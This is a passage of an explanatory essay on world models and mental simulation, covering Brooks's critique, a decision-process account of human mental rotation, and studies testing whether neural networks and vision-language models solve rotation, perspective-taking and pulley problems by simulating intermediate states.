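Early AI researchers wrote their world models by hand. Quanta Magazine gives the example of SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s that could answer questions about a simulated table of blocks, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Such models couldn't handle more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model" and that explicit representations "simply get in the way".

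Brooks built robots that connected sensing to movement through layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering. A robot can check whether a chair is in its way by looking, which gives it current information. A stored model may be wrong, as it was for Sutton's agents when their route closed.

Some of the human evidence supports Brooks's view. People's eye movements during mental rotation and the success of Chen and colleagues' model of planning suggest that people store as little as they can when they can look instead.

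But looking can't show an agent what would happen if it took an action it hasn't tried. In Sokoban, for example, a player who pushes a box into a corner to see what happens may make the puzzle unsolvable. Brooks's objection is also strongest against hand-written models, because an agent that learns its model can correct it. The best reply to Brooks is probably to accept half of his claim and have agents look at the world to find out its current state, but use a model to work out what could happen.

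The objection that many agents do well with no explicit model is harder to answer. Weber and colleagues acknowledged that such agents accounted for most recent successes in complex settings where the agent had no ready-made simulator. In the ordinary version of their Pac-Man game, the agent whose "model" only returned the current picture scored 919, while the agent with a real model scored 859. The real model was more useful in the other four games, especially those where rewards were rare and the player had to anticipate the ghosts.

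Supporters of world models sometimes reply that a successful agent must have learned a model implicitly. This may be true of some agents, but researchers have to test for the model separately, because otherwise every success would count as evidence for one. Kosslyn made much the same objection to Pylyshyn's appeals to tacit knowledge.

### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models have revived this question because nobody designs them to contain a world model. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that prominent researchers, including Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, had concluded from abilities such as playing the board game Othello that language models must contain something like Craik's small-scale model. But it also reported that researchers who looked for one had mostly found "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that needn't agree with one another.

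Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give directions between points in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, although it hadn't learned a coherent map of the streets. When the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance fell sharply.

This is close to the test Tolman and Honzik gave their rats. In both experiments, blocking a route distinguishes a system that has learned how the routes connect from one that has only learned which turns usually work. The rats found another way through, but the language model mostly didn't.

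The Manhattan experiment shows that nearly perfect answers aren't evidence of a coherent model. It tested one system with one kind of training, so it leaves open whether language models can learn a coherent map, and it is weak evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026. People's judgements can also be inconsistent, as in the pendulum study, so the Manhattan result is a better argument for giving agents coherent models than for thinking that people always have them.

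### World-model research in late 2026

Quanta Magazine reports that LeCun, Hassabis and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential for AI that is truly smart, scientific and safe, but researchers disagree about how to build them. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would emerge if they trained networks on enough video, 3D simulations and text, while LeCun thought it would take a new architecture.

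By 2026, world-model researchers could cite classic work from their own field. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses Ha and Schmidhuber's system as its simple teaching example but warns that it is small by modern standards. The later Dreamer systems train the equivalents of V and M together instead of one after the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* defines a model's error by how much it harms planning, not by how poorly the model fits the data. By that standard, a world model can ignore details that don't affect any decision, such as the leaves on the trees.

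Long simulations remain difficult. *Context Compaction for World Models* (October 2026) describes agents that explore simulated rooms and later return to them. On each return, the world model must predict what the room looks like from a record of what the agent has seen. Two of the four models tested lost almost all of their ability to use earlier parts of the record once it included their own predicted frames. Both process part of their input through a window that covers only recent frames. An agent that plans far ahead can't avoid this situation, because after the first imagined step it has only its own predictions to go on.

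## How can mental rotation be written as an agent running a learned model?

Someone who imagines rotating a cube figure has to choose which way to turn it and when to stop, even though the figure never moves. *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (Hamrick, 2019) treats each imagined turn as an action, so we can describe mental rotation in the same terms as a robot choosing its next move.

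Mental rotation can be written as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, which reinforcement learning researchers use to describe an agent that can't see everything it needs to know. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

### The parts of the process

For a cube figure, the parts are as follows:

- The *state*, *s*, is a full description of the situation. Here it is the figure's three-dimensional shape and its current orientation.
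- The *observation*, *o*, is what the agent perceives, such as a flat drawing of the figure from one side.
- The *action*, *a*, is a change the agent chooses, such as "turn 20 degrees clockwise".
- The *transition function*, *f*, is the transition model of earlier sections: *sₜ₊₁* = *f*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*).
- The *observation function*, *O*, gives the view that a state would produce: *oₜ* = *O*(*sₜ*). A graphics program does this when it draws an object.
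- The *recognition function*, *O*⁻¹, works back from a view to a state: *sₜ* = *O*⁻¹(*oₜ*).
- The *policy*, *π*, chooses the action: *aₜ* = *π*(*sₜ*).

A further function can score the outcome, for instance by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

The state is hidden because a drawing leaves out some information about the object. An arm that points away from the viewer looks short, and one cube may hide another. Recognition is therefore a best guess, and it can use memories of earlier views.

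A robot's actions change the world, and its camera then supplies a new observation. In mental rotation, the actions change only the state the person imagines, and an imagined view replaces the new observation. Hamrick describes predictions about falling towers in the same way, except that the person doesn't choose any actions. They look at the tower once and run *f*, whereas mental rotation also needs a policy to choose the actions.

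### Turning a figure through 120 degrees

Suppose two drawings show the same figure in orientations 120 degrees apart, and the agent can turn its imagined figure 20 degrees at a time.

1. The recognition function works out the first figure's shape and orientation from its drawing.

2. The policy chooses "turn 20 degrees clockwise".

3. The transition function gives the figure's new orientation, now 100 degrees from the target.

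4. The observation function draws the figure in that orientation, and the agent compares the result with the second drawing. They don't match, so it returns to the second step.

The remaining angle falls to 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 degrees. After six applications of the transition function, the views match and the agent answers "same".

At 60 degrees a second, each step takes a third of a second, including the drawing and the comparison. With one second for everything else, the whole response takes

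*T* = 1 + 6 × ⅓ = 3 seconds.

At 50 degrees a second, which fits the 1971 averages better, it would take 3.4 seconds. For any angle *θ* that is a multiple of the step size *δ*,

*T* = *a* + (*θ*/*δ*)*τ*,

where *τ* is the time per step and *a* now stands for the base time. This is a straight line with a slope of *τ*/*δ*. For angles in between, it would be a staircase, but Shepard and Metzler tested only multiples of 20 degrees, so their data couldn't show the difference.

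The line appears because every step covers the same angle and takes the same time, and because the agent turns the right way and stops at the match. The small steps are an extra assumption, as in Kosslyn's program, because the definition of *f* doesn't require them. A learned model might take an action such as "turn 120 degrees" as input and produce the final state in one step. If that step also took a third of a second, the agent would answer in 1.33 seconds whether the figures were 20, 120 or 180 degrees apart, and the line would be flat.

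The choice of direction matters just as much. An agent that picked a direction at random and kept going would turn a 120-degree pair through either 120 or 240 degrees, and a 20-degree pair through either 20 or 340. Both average 180 degrees, so its average time would be four seconds at every angle except zero. To produce the rising line, the policy has to find the shorter direction before turning the figure very far.

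The agent also needs a rule for when to stop rotating mirror-image pairs, since no rotation makes them match. An agent that tried a full rotation before giving up would take 7 seconds, but people averaged 3.8 seconds.

### Which way should the agent turn?

Most earlier theories gave little account of how people choose which way to rotate an object. Hamrick and Griffiths (2014), in *What to simulate?*, point out that Anderson dismissed the direction of rotation as a "technical difficulty". Funt's program and a later model by Just and Carpenter worked out the axis and direction before rotating anything, which assumes people can easily tell which points on the two objects correspond.

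Hamrick and Griffiths compared four policies with the response times of 200 people, who judged pairs of flat shapes with five or six corners. Each policy could turn the image by a small random amount, flip it over or go back to the start.

The first policy received the matching corners from the researchers, calculated the correct turn and carried it out. The second tried a step in a random direction, reversed if the match got worse, and continued until the match was good enough. The third kept turning only while the match improved, so it could stop at an orientation that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The fourth used *active sampling*, choosing whichever image would most reduce its uncertainty about "same" or "mirror image", and answered when it was 95% confident.

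Hamrick and Griffiths concluded that only active sampling gave a plausible account of how people use mental rotation, although another policy matched people's response times more closely. That policy was told which corners matched, and its number of actions correlated with response times at 0.56, compared with 0.31 for the better version of active sampling. But choosing which way to rotate is difficult because people aren't told which corners match, so the policy's higher correlation doesn't explain how they choose.

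They also noted that searching all orientations for the best match wouldn't produce Shepard and Metzler's straight line. Such a search takes about as much work for a small angle as for a large one.

### Pictures, descriptions and actions

Hamrick uses the same framework to compare theories of imagery, which differ in what the transition function operates on.

An *observation-transition model* predicts the next picture straight from the current one:

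*oₜ₊₁* = *f*(*oₜ*, *aₜ*).

Hamrick relates this to the depictive theory because the model works on pictures and its intermediate calculations keep a two-dimensional layout. Kosslyn's hand-built program rotated letters in roughly this way. A learned version might also rotate a cube figure in depth, which his program couldn't do, but its knowledge of solid objects would be in the network's connections, not in the picture.

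Another kind of model first translates the picture into a form that its designers have chosen, then makes its predictions in that form. Hamrick calls it a *prior-constrained latent* model, where "latent" means that the agent infers the state instead of observing it. The form might be physical quantities, such as positions and masses, or symbols such as *on(A, B)*, meaning that block A is on block B. Hamrick relates the symbolic version to the propositional theory. For a letter R on its side, the symbolic model's transition function might change "top points right" to "top points up".

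Designers can also leave the form of the state to training, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's system. The state then consists of whatever numbers help the network predict future observations, and these often don't correspond to anything as clear as position or orientation. Hamrick doesn't match this kind of model to either theory, and it is hard to see which one it would support. A list of numbers that can generate a picture isn't necessarily laid out like one, and it needn't contain symbols either.

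Hamrick notes that the depictive and propositional theories pay little attention to policies and rewards, whereas enactive theories closely connect imagery with action. Her example is Rick Grush's emulation theory, in which people imagine by running internal models that also help them control their movements. This theory is easy to write as a decision process because it already contains a model. If an enactive account rejected inner representations altogether, the transition function would have nothing to operate on.

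These matches are loose, and Hamrick calls them only "echoes" of the theories. Anderson's proof that either format can produce the same response times still applies, but a theorist who uses these matches must specify the processes as well as the format. Researchers could then train networks of each kind and compare them with people. Hamrick suggests doing this for visual, auditory and motor imagery, to find out whether the three differ in their mechanisms or only in the data they handle.

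### A few slow steps or many fast ones

People and machines differ greatly in how much they simulate. Some predictions in the brain are fast. The motor system has to predict the results of a movement in under 100 milliseconds to control it, and a rat's place cells run through a future path in about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Hamrick thinks current planning methods most resemble these fast predictions, because they run a model many times, faster than real time, before the agent decides.

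Mental rotation takes seconds, so the agent in the worked example has time for only six steps. A planner that examined every series of six turns, each clockwise or anticlockwise, would apply the transition function 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 times. At a third of a second each, that would take 42 seconds.

People's simulations also leave out detail and sometimes get the physics wrong. Nearly all the planning methods that Hamrick reviewed assume a mostly accurate model. She concluded that none could yet match what people achieve with "only a handful" of incomplete simulations. The estimate of three to seven runs for block towers is consistent with that number.

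Mental rotation is a fairly easy case because once the agent knows which direction to rotate, it has nothing left to search. People's ability to do it in a few steps is therefore weak evidence that they could plan a journey or a chess game as efficiently.

### A network that draws unseen views

In *Neural scene representation and rendering* (2018), Eslami, Rezende and colleagues at DeepMind described the Generative Query Network, which they trained partly on objects modelled on Shepard and Metzler's. The network receives a few pictures of a scene, along with the camera's position for each, and predicts how the scene would look from another position.

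It has two parts. The *representation network*, *ψ*, turns each picture *x* and its viewpoint *v* into a list of numbers, and the system adds the lists together:

*r* = *ψ*(*x*₁, *v*₁) + *ψ*(*x*₂, *v*₂) + … + *ψ*(*x*_K, *v*_K).

The *generation network*, *g*, takes *r* and a new viewpoint *v*_q and gives a probability distribution over pictures:

*g*(*x* | *v*_q, *r*) = ∫ *g*(*x*, *z* | *v*_q, *r*) d*z*.

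The random variables *z* supply details that *r* doesn't specify. If one object hides part of another, different values of *z* produce different plausible versions of the hidden part.

Eslami and colleagues trained both networks together, without object labels, to assign the highest possible probability to the real picture from the new viewpoint. They used an approximation because the exact calculation was too hard. The representation network doesn't receive the new viewpoint, so *r* has to contain the information needed to predict any view. For rooms containing a few objects, an *r* of as few as 256 numbers was enough for predictions that were mostly indistinguishable from the real views.

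According to DeepMind's *gqn-datasets*, a computer made the cube figures by placing randomly coloured cubes one after another along a path that never crossed itself, with five cubes in the easy version and seven in the hard one. The camera then moved around each figure at a fixed distance, which shows the same sides as turning the figure would. Other training sets contained rooms, mazes and a robot arm. Eslami and Rezende's (2018) announcement on DeepMind's website shows a multicoloured figure spinning through views that the network generated.

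In Hamrick's terms, the representation network does the recognition and the generation network is an observation function with a movable camera. The model has no policy, and no transition function that carries the scene from one state to the next. The user supplies a viewpoint and the network draws that view directly. The generation network builds its picture over several layers, but it uses the same number of layers whether the camera has moved by 20 degrees or 120. On Shepard and Metzler's task, its response time would therefore not increase with the angle of rotation.

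Someone could make a figure appear to turn, as in the spinning figure, by requesting views 20 degrees apart. The intermediate orientations would then appear because that person requested them. A system can therefore learn what an object looks like from every side without going through one orientation to reach another.

The coloured cubes also remove much of the difficulty people face, because a red cube in one view usually corresponds to a red cube in the next. Shepard and Metzler's cubes all looked alike. In addition, the network learned to draw accurate pictures rather than to tell an object from its mirror image.

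However, its representation was useful for acting. An agent that received *r* learned to move a robot arm to a coloured object with about a quarter as many interactions as one that received raw pixels. This supports the case for learning about scenes before learning to act in them, but it isn't evidence for simulation, because the agent chose its movements directly from *r* without imagining their results.

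### Rotating figures in virtual reality

A model first released in December 2025 comes closer to the original task. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first had 19 people compare ten-cube figures that differed by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees around a vertical axis. They excluded four people who were unusually slow even when the figures were aligned. In one condition, participants could turn one figure with a thumbstick. The figure vanished while it turned, and a ball moving around a ring showed the angle.

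Response times for matching figures rose roughly in a straight line with the angle between them when people had no thumbstick, but with one, people were about as fast at 180 degrees as at 120. They turned the figure about once per trial, by 73 degrees on average, and usually left it within 45 degrees of the other one before answering. Gardony and colleagues' students had also stopped well short of lining the figures up.

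Khazoum and colleagues take this as evidence that people can jump between orientations. They also note that some responses at large angles were almost as fast as those at small ones, which is hard to explain if everyone turns an image at a fixed speed.

The design may have encouraged jumps, though. People had no reason to turn a figure slowly when they couldn't watch it, and the instructions told them they didn't need to align the two figures. The researchers also counted a movement as an action only if it was faster than 150 degrees a second. Some of the fast responses may have been lucky guesses, since half of all guesses would be right.

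Khazoum and colleagues also argue that people did no mental rotation after the last turn, because they then took about a second to answer whatever the starting angle. But the remaining angle was similar in each case, so people could have finished the rotation in their heads and still taken the same time. A better test would be whether they took longer when the remaining angle was larger.

### Three networks and a loop

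The researchers proposed that people describe a figure differently depending on which quarter of the circle it faces. Their model writes the figure as nine moves from cube to cube, each of them up, down, left, right, forward or back. One figure might be

*right, right, up, up, up, back, back, down, down.*

Turning it by a quarter of a circle changes "right" to "forward" and "back" to "right", which gives

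*forward, forward, up, up, up, right, right, down, down.*

Smaller turns within the same quarter leave the description unchanged.

The first of the model's three networks converts a picture into a three-dimensional grid, with 32 positions along each side and 64 numbers at each position. During training, it encoded two views of the same figure, rotated each grid to match the other view, and drew the result. The second network translates the grid into the nine moves. The third compares two descriptions and chooses one of five outputs: "same", "mirror image", a 90-degree turn in either direction, or a 180-degree turn. If it chooses a turn, the model rotates one grid, describes it again, and compares again. It fails the trial if it hasn't answered after six turns.

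This model combines both sides of the imagery debate, since it rotates a spatial grid but compares symbolic descriptions. It can reach an answer without drawing the rotated figure. The first network is the recognition function and the third is the policy, but the researchers programmed the transition function instead of training it. It is a matrix calculation that can rotate the grid by any angle in one step.

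### How much of the human curve does it explain?

The model was right on 96% of trials with figures it had not seen in training. The table shows the average number of turns it made when it correctly judged matching figures. The table converts turns into times by allowing one second for everything else and 1.94 seconds per turn, chosen so that the model agrees with steady rotation at 120 degrees.

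| Angle | Average turns | Predicted time | Steady rotation at 60° a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.00 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 60° | 0.71 | 2.4 s | 2.0 s |
| 120° | 1.03 | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 180° | 1.03 | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |

The predicted times rise up to 120 degrees and then stop, while people without the thumbstick kept getting slower.

The model's average number of turns rises with the angle because more trials need a single turn. Each description covers 90 degrees, and the figures start in random orientations, so two figures 60 degrees apart fall in different quarters 60/90, or about 67%, of the time. The model makes one turn when they do and none when they don't. Figures 120 or 180 degrees apart are always in different quarters, and one turn is enough. This reasoning predicts averages of 0, 0.67, 1 and 1 turns at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees, very close to the model's. An average that increases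 with the angle can therefore occur without gradual rotation.

To explain the slower responses at 180 degrees, Khazoum and colleagues suggest that the brain takes longer to rotate through larger angles, perhaps because neighbouring cells pass activity along step by step. Funt's program worked on a similar principle. The explanation is plausible and fits the thumbstick results, where a quick hand movement replaced the mental turn. But it brings back the gradual process that the jumps were supposed to replace.

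Cooper's interrupted rotations are also a problem for the model, because the results are consistent only with jumps of 30 degrees or less. The model's policy produces turns of 90 or 180 degrees, so it would have no intermediate state at 60 degrees when rotating to 120. Khazoum and colleagues accept that people can rotate images continuously, but think people may also jump in other tasks.

The model also learned from 200 of the 288 possible figures of this type and can't handle other kinds of shape, but people can do the task with unfamiliar objects. Its policy handles only turns around a vertical axis, so it can't reproduce Shepard and Metzler's finding that turning a figure in the plane of the page takes about as long as turning it in depth.

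The model doesn't need to rotate the objects to tell whether they match. When the researchers trained a larger network to judge this directly from the two original descriptions, it got 97% right. They speculate that people rotate objects because doing so also tells them the angle between the two views. Someone fitting a key into a lock needs to know that angle, although Shepard and Metzler never asked their participants for it.

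## Do AI models solve rotation problems by simulation?

Khazoum and colleagues built their model to imitate people turning cube figures. Researchers also give rotation problems to AI models that weren't designed for them. One reason is that psychologists have decades of human results for comparison. Another is that a rotation is hard to put into words, so the task tests whether a model can do more with a picture than describe it. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (2025) uses mental rotation as one of its tasks for telling people from machines.

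Correct answers are weak evidence of how a model reached them, since one of Khazoum and colleagues' networks did very well without rotating anything. The pattern of mistakes can be more informative. When Aubret and Triesch simulated infants watching a hidden toy turn, their network did worst near 0 and 180 degrees, probably because the right and wrong outcomes looked most alike there. A system that turned the toy gradually should have done best on the smallest turns.

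### What would count as simulation in a machine?

Suppose a system judges a letter tilted 120 degrees by turning it upright in 20-degree steps. Researchers should be able to find internal states that represent 100, 80 and 60 degrees, in that order. Larger tilts should take more steps. If a researcher resets the state from 60 degrees to 80, the system should either need one extra step or stop 20 degrees short.

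The last test matters most, because a system can contain a state without using it. A prediction as specific as "20 degrees short" also helps rule out the possibility that altering the network simply broke it. Processing that increases with the angle of rotation is weaker evidence, since Khazoum and colleagues' model showed the same increase while rotating in 90-degree jumps.

The amount of computation is also awkward to measure in a machine. A network that answers in a single pass uses the same number of layers for every angle, so its computation can't increase with the angle. A model that writes out its reasoning or draws pictures along the way can take more steps on harder problems, and researchers can count those steps.

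### Mistakes at the angles where people are slow

Most tests have used *vision-language models*, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four of these models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The people and the models had to say whether two letters at different tilts were the same or mirror images.

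As the angle grew, people slowed down and the models made more mistakes. Across the ten angles from 0 to 90 degrees, people's response times and the models' accuracy correlated at −0.88. Beyond 90 degrees, the models' accuracy was already too low to fall much further. On a harder set of trials, at 90 to 270 degrees, they got about 48% right. Across all angles, people got 79.6% right and the models 56.7%. Models trained to reason at length in text, such as o3, got only 58.1% right.

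Budny and colleagues conclude that the models lack the step-by-step visual processing that people use. This may be true, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because a wider angle could make the task harder for people and models for different reasons. A model that did simulate, badly, would also get worse with angle. If each 10-degree step succeeds with probability *p*, and the model guesses after any failure, its accuracy after *n* steps is

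½ + ½*pⁿ*.

With *p* at 0.95, accuracy falls from about 95% at 20 degrees to about 82% at 90.

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, found that accuracy can fall as two viewpoints diverge for a much simpler reason than simulation. Their pictures show a room from above, with a person in it and a symbol such as a 6 on the floor, and the model has to say what the person sees. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82% when the person's viewpoint was close to the viewer's to 7% when it was nearly opposite. The model seems to have reported the symbol as it appeared in the picture, which is right only when the two viewpoints roughly agree.

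Two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did best when the viewpoints were shared or opposite. For o4-mini, accuracy was 45% within 45 degrees of a shared view, about 30% at the angles in between, and 57% within 45 degrees of the opposite view. If the models worked by gradual turning, the opposite view should be the hardest, and people do take longest there. The models' results look more like those of a rule that swaps a symbol with its upside-down version, which would not help at 90 degrees.

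Budny and colleagues also let o3 use software to crop and rotate the pictures. On 100 of the harder letter trials, o3 then got 88.8% right, compared with 75.2% for people. They treat this as causal evidence that the models had lacked step-by-step processing. But the software did the rotating, so the result shows only that o3 could use a rotated picture once it had one.

### Counting pulleys

Shortcuts turn up in mechanical problems too. Hegarty's studies of pulleys suggested that people follow the movement from one part to the next. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave language models a related problem, to work out a pulley system's mechanical advantage:

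mechanical advantage = distance the rope moves / distance the weight rises.

With a mechanical advantage of 4, a person raises the weight with a quarter of the force needed to lift it directly, but pulls four metres of rope for each metre it rises.

The four models, from 2023 and 2024, received each diagram as drawing code, with stray parts added as distractors. They gave the exact answer 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, even though Robertson and Wolff had added pulleys that only redirect the rope and give no mechanical advantage. The models apparently used the number of pulleys as a rule of thumb, which often works.

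In two further tests, the researchers checked whether the models did more than count pulleys. Each test paired a working system with a useless one that had the same number of pulleys. When the useless system was made of unconnected parts, the models chose correctly 80.7% of the time. When its parts were connected but pulling the rope didn't move the weight, the two models still available chose correctly 50.8% of the time. GPT-4o alone scored 55%, slightly above chance, but success on a pair didn't carry over when the researchers swapped left and right.

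The connected but useless pulley system is a good test because anyone who follows the rope from the hand to the weight will notice that the weight doesn't move. The models failed this test, so they probably weren't simulating the pull. However, Robertson and Wolff didn't test people on the drawing code, and most people would struggle to picture a pulley system from a list of coordinates.

### Orientation inside the network

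A model might represent orientation well and still answer badly. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of networks that turn a picture into lists of numbers, one list per layer. They used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to extract a fact from that activity. Given the lists for two pictures, the probe classified the pair as either one object seen from two angles or an object and its mirror image.

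Probes did better with networks that had learned from pictures without category labels than with one trained to name objects. Naming a chair doesn't require knowing which way it faces, so a network trained only to name objects may discard that information. For cube figures turned about a vertical axis, most networks held the information best in their middle layers and lost much of it towards the final layers. When the viewpoint could change freely in three dimensions, only the largest version of DINOv3, a network from Meta, kept enough information for the probe to succeed, and only around layer 18 or 19.

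The researchers also gave the largest networks pictures of one figure at successive angles through a full turn. In a layer where the probe succeeded, the internal states formed a smooth circle, with neighbouring angles next to each other. In an early layer, they did not. The circular arrangement is very close to Shepard's second-order isomorphism, in which relations among internal states match relations among the objects.

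The circle shows that the network has a state for 60 degrees, between its states for 40 and 80. But each point came from a separate picture. Given a figure at 120 degrees, the network produces the state for 120 degrees without passing through 60. The probe also did the comparing, after training on thousands of labelled pairs, so the paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. These networks represent orientations well and produce each one directly, much like DeepMind's Generative Query Network.

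Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested rotation more directly in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*. They asked nine small open models how a string of characters would read upside down. For example, "p6" becomes "9d". Given pictures, the best model read 95% of the original strings and 96% of the rotated ones, but it predicted the rotated reading only 6% of the time. Models also did badly when given the string as text. They could have answered without rotating anything, by reversing the order and swapping each character for its upside-down counterpart, so they failed at this shortcut as well as at the rotation.

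In one of these models, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the internal state during prediction came to resemble its state when reading a picture that really was upside down. But in the last layers, the answer reverted to the original string. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model partly represents the rotated view but doesn't use it.

This would be an interesting partial success, but the comparison has a flaw. The condition that matched the prediction task most closely had both a picture and wording about rotation in common with it, while the other two conditions each had only one of these. That overlap alone might explain why the states were similar. A better control would pair the *original* picture with a claim that someone had already rotated it. The test also covered only half-turns, so it can't show whether anything in the model represents the angles in between.

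### Drawing the steps

Some newer models can generate pictures as they reason, which makes their intermediate states visible. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, trained BAGEL, an open model, to do this on seven tasks. The worked examples used in training included pictures of each stage in one version, described the stages in symbols in another, and left the stages out in a third.

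Pictures helped the model predict where the holes would be when a folded, punched sheet of paper was unfolded. They also helped it track a bouncing ball, follow a series of changes to a group of objects, and count the coloured cubes visible from a side of a stack it hadn't been shown. In photographs of rooms, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 60.9% on questions about where an object was relative to the camera, and from 37.3% to 54.4% on the same kind of question about regions of the room. Accuracy stayed level or fell slightly on the other four kinds of question about position. Pictures gave no clear benefit in mazes or in Sokoban.

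The paper-folding task closely resembles Shepard and Feng's. The model draws the sheet after each unfolding, and each drawing becomes part of the next step's input, so the number of steps grows with the number of folds. This is mental simulation as defined at the start, or at least a machine version of it.

The version that used symbols was also simulating, since it kept one table of the squares the paper covered and another of the holes, and updated both at each unfolding. Its poorer results are therefore evidence about format. The picture version reached similar accuracy with less than a quarter of the training examples, probably because BAGEL had already learned a good deal about symmetry from pictures. Anderson's warning about separating a format from the processes that use it applies here too.

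In the maze task, Wu and colleagues found that the model represented its position internally without being asked to and without writing it down. They replaced every position in the worked examples with a blank, then trained a probe to recover the positions from the model's internal activity. The probe was almost always right on the trained network but did no better than guessing on an untrained copy. This internal representation may be why drawing the maze added nothing.

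Generating pictures can also make a model less accurate. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PSI-0.6, a model that can both answer questions and predict pictures, on how a simulated room would look after someone moved an object. The model got 73.1% right when it answered directly and 50.7% when it first generated a picture of the outcome. The generated pictures lost details that the questions depended on.

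### Agents that have a simulator and don't use it

Accuracy isn't the only obstacle. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models try an action in a simulator before taking it. In four tasks that involved acting, including Sokoban and steering a robot arm, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

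Seven of the nine models did no better on average with the simulator, and six of those did worse. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 gained one point overall, though it improved from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Forcing the models to simulate before every action made their performance worse. On questions about pictures, where a video generator served as the simulator, GPT-5 never used it, and access barely changed any model's score.

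The models often got stuck in loops, simulating and replanning without moving. On the picture questions, they tended to simulate the answer they already favoured, and a video generator will usually produce a video showing whatever answer it is given. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possible answers and comparing each with the evidence.

Weber and colleagues' Sokoban agents benefited from a much less reliable model, but they had learned through training how to interpret its predictions, whereas Qian and colleagues' models had only instructions and examples. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether simulation is useful to machines in general, but it does show that a transition model isn't enough without a policy for deciding what to simulate and when to stop.

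### Results from the second half of 2026

Most of these studies tested models that are now old. On Liu and colleagues' questions about real tabletop scenes, published in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra got 89.9% right, Claude Fable 5.1 got 88.9%, and people got 77.2%. On simulated rooms, GPT-6 Astra got 60.2% and people got 64.2%. The human score for the rooms comes from only 120 answers and could be off by about nine points either way, so GPT-6 Astra and people are effectively level on that test.

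Liu and colleagues also measured how much a model's score drops when it has to imagine the outcome instead of seeing it. On the real scenes, GPT-6 Astra dropped 3.1 percentage points, Claude Fable 5.1 dropped 5.0, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, dropped 13.

These results are impressive, but the task doesn't require simulating successive states. The questions about real scenes give each movement in centimetres, along with the width of a landmark for scale. A model can estimate an object's position, add the movement to it and compare the result with the positions of other objects. For most of the questions, the object's position halfway through the movement doesn't affect the answer.

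Models still do badly on some tests of rotation itself. *Spatial-IQ* (July 2026) reports scores on 90-degree mental rotation that range from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude. It also reports the correlation between success on the 90-degree and 180-degree problems for the same scene, which was 0.39 for people and around 0.2 for most of the leading models. If a single rotation process handled both problems, success on one should predict success on the other fairly well. The models' lower correlation hints that they use less consistent methods than people do, though lucky guesses would also lower it.

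Models' performance varies a lot with the kind of problem. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), ten commercially hosted models averaged 62.8% on physical and mechanical reasoning but 39.5% on problems about connections and routes. *SpaceAct* (2026) lets models act in three-dimensional puzzles and look at the result after every move. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the puzzles and GPT-6 Astra 84.1%, while seven of the ten models tested averaged 25.6%. Because the models can see the result of each move, they may score well by using the world as its own model, as Brooks advised, as much as through any foresight.

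### With simulation, without it, or neither?

Small networks trained for one task offer an example of spatial reasoning without simulation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 420,000 questions about simulated rooms, which raised its accuracy on new rooms from 46.9% to 76.3%, well above people's. It answered without drawing or describing any intermediate stages. DINOv3 with a probe distinguishes cube figures from their mirror images using the same number of layers for every angle. These networks might still do something like a rotation from one layer to the next, but their success isn't evidence that they do.

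BAGEL's paper folding is the best evidence for simulation. Its stages are visible and in the right order, and harder problems take more of them. But BAGEL learned these stages from training examples that already contained them, so the result shows that a model can benefit from simulating, not that models start simulating on their own. BAGEL's tracking of positions in a maze is more suggestive of that, because it had no examples that spelled the positions out.

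It is not yet known whether the strongest general models solve rotation problems by simulation, because their scores don't reveal the method and their makers disclose too little about the process. Liu and colleagues note that even when they ask these models for a direct answer, the models may be doing hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 5.6 points higher on the simulated rooms at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest, so extra steps of some kind help, but those steps could be arithmetic rather than simulation.

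Researchers could get better evidence from existing models. They could give a reasoning model cube figures at many angles and measure how much text it produces at each, as Shepard and Metzler timed their participants. With BAGEL, they could replace one of the model's drawings with a drawing of the sheet that has a hole in the wrong place. If the final count of holes changed exactly as the altered drawing implies, the model would be using its drawings to reach the answer. If the count stayed the same, the drawings would only illustrate an answer the model had reached some other way.
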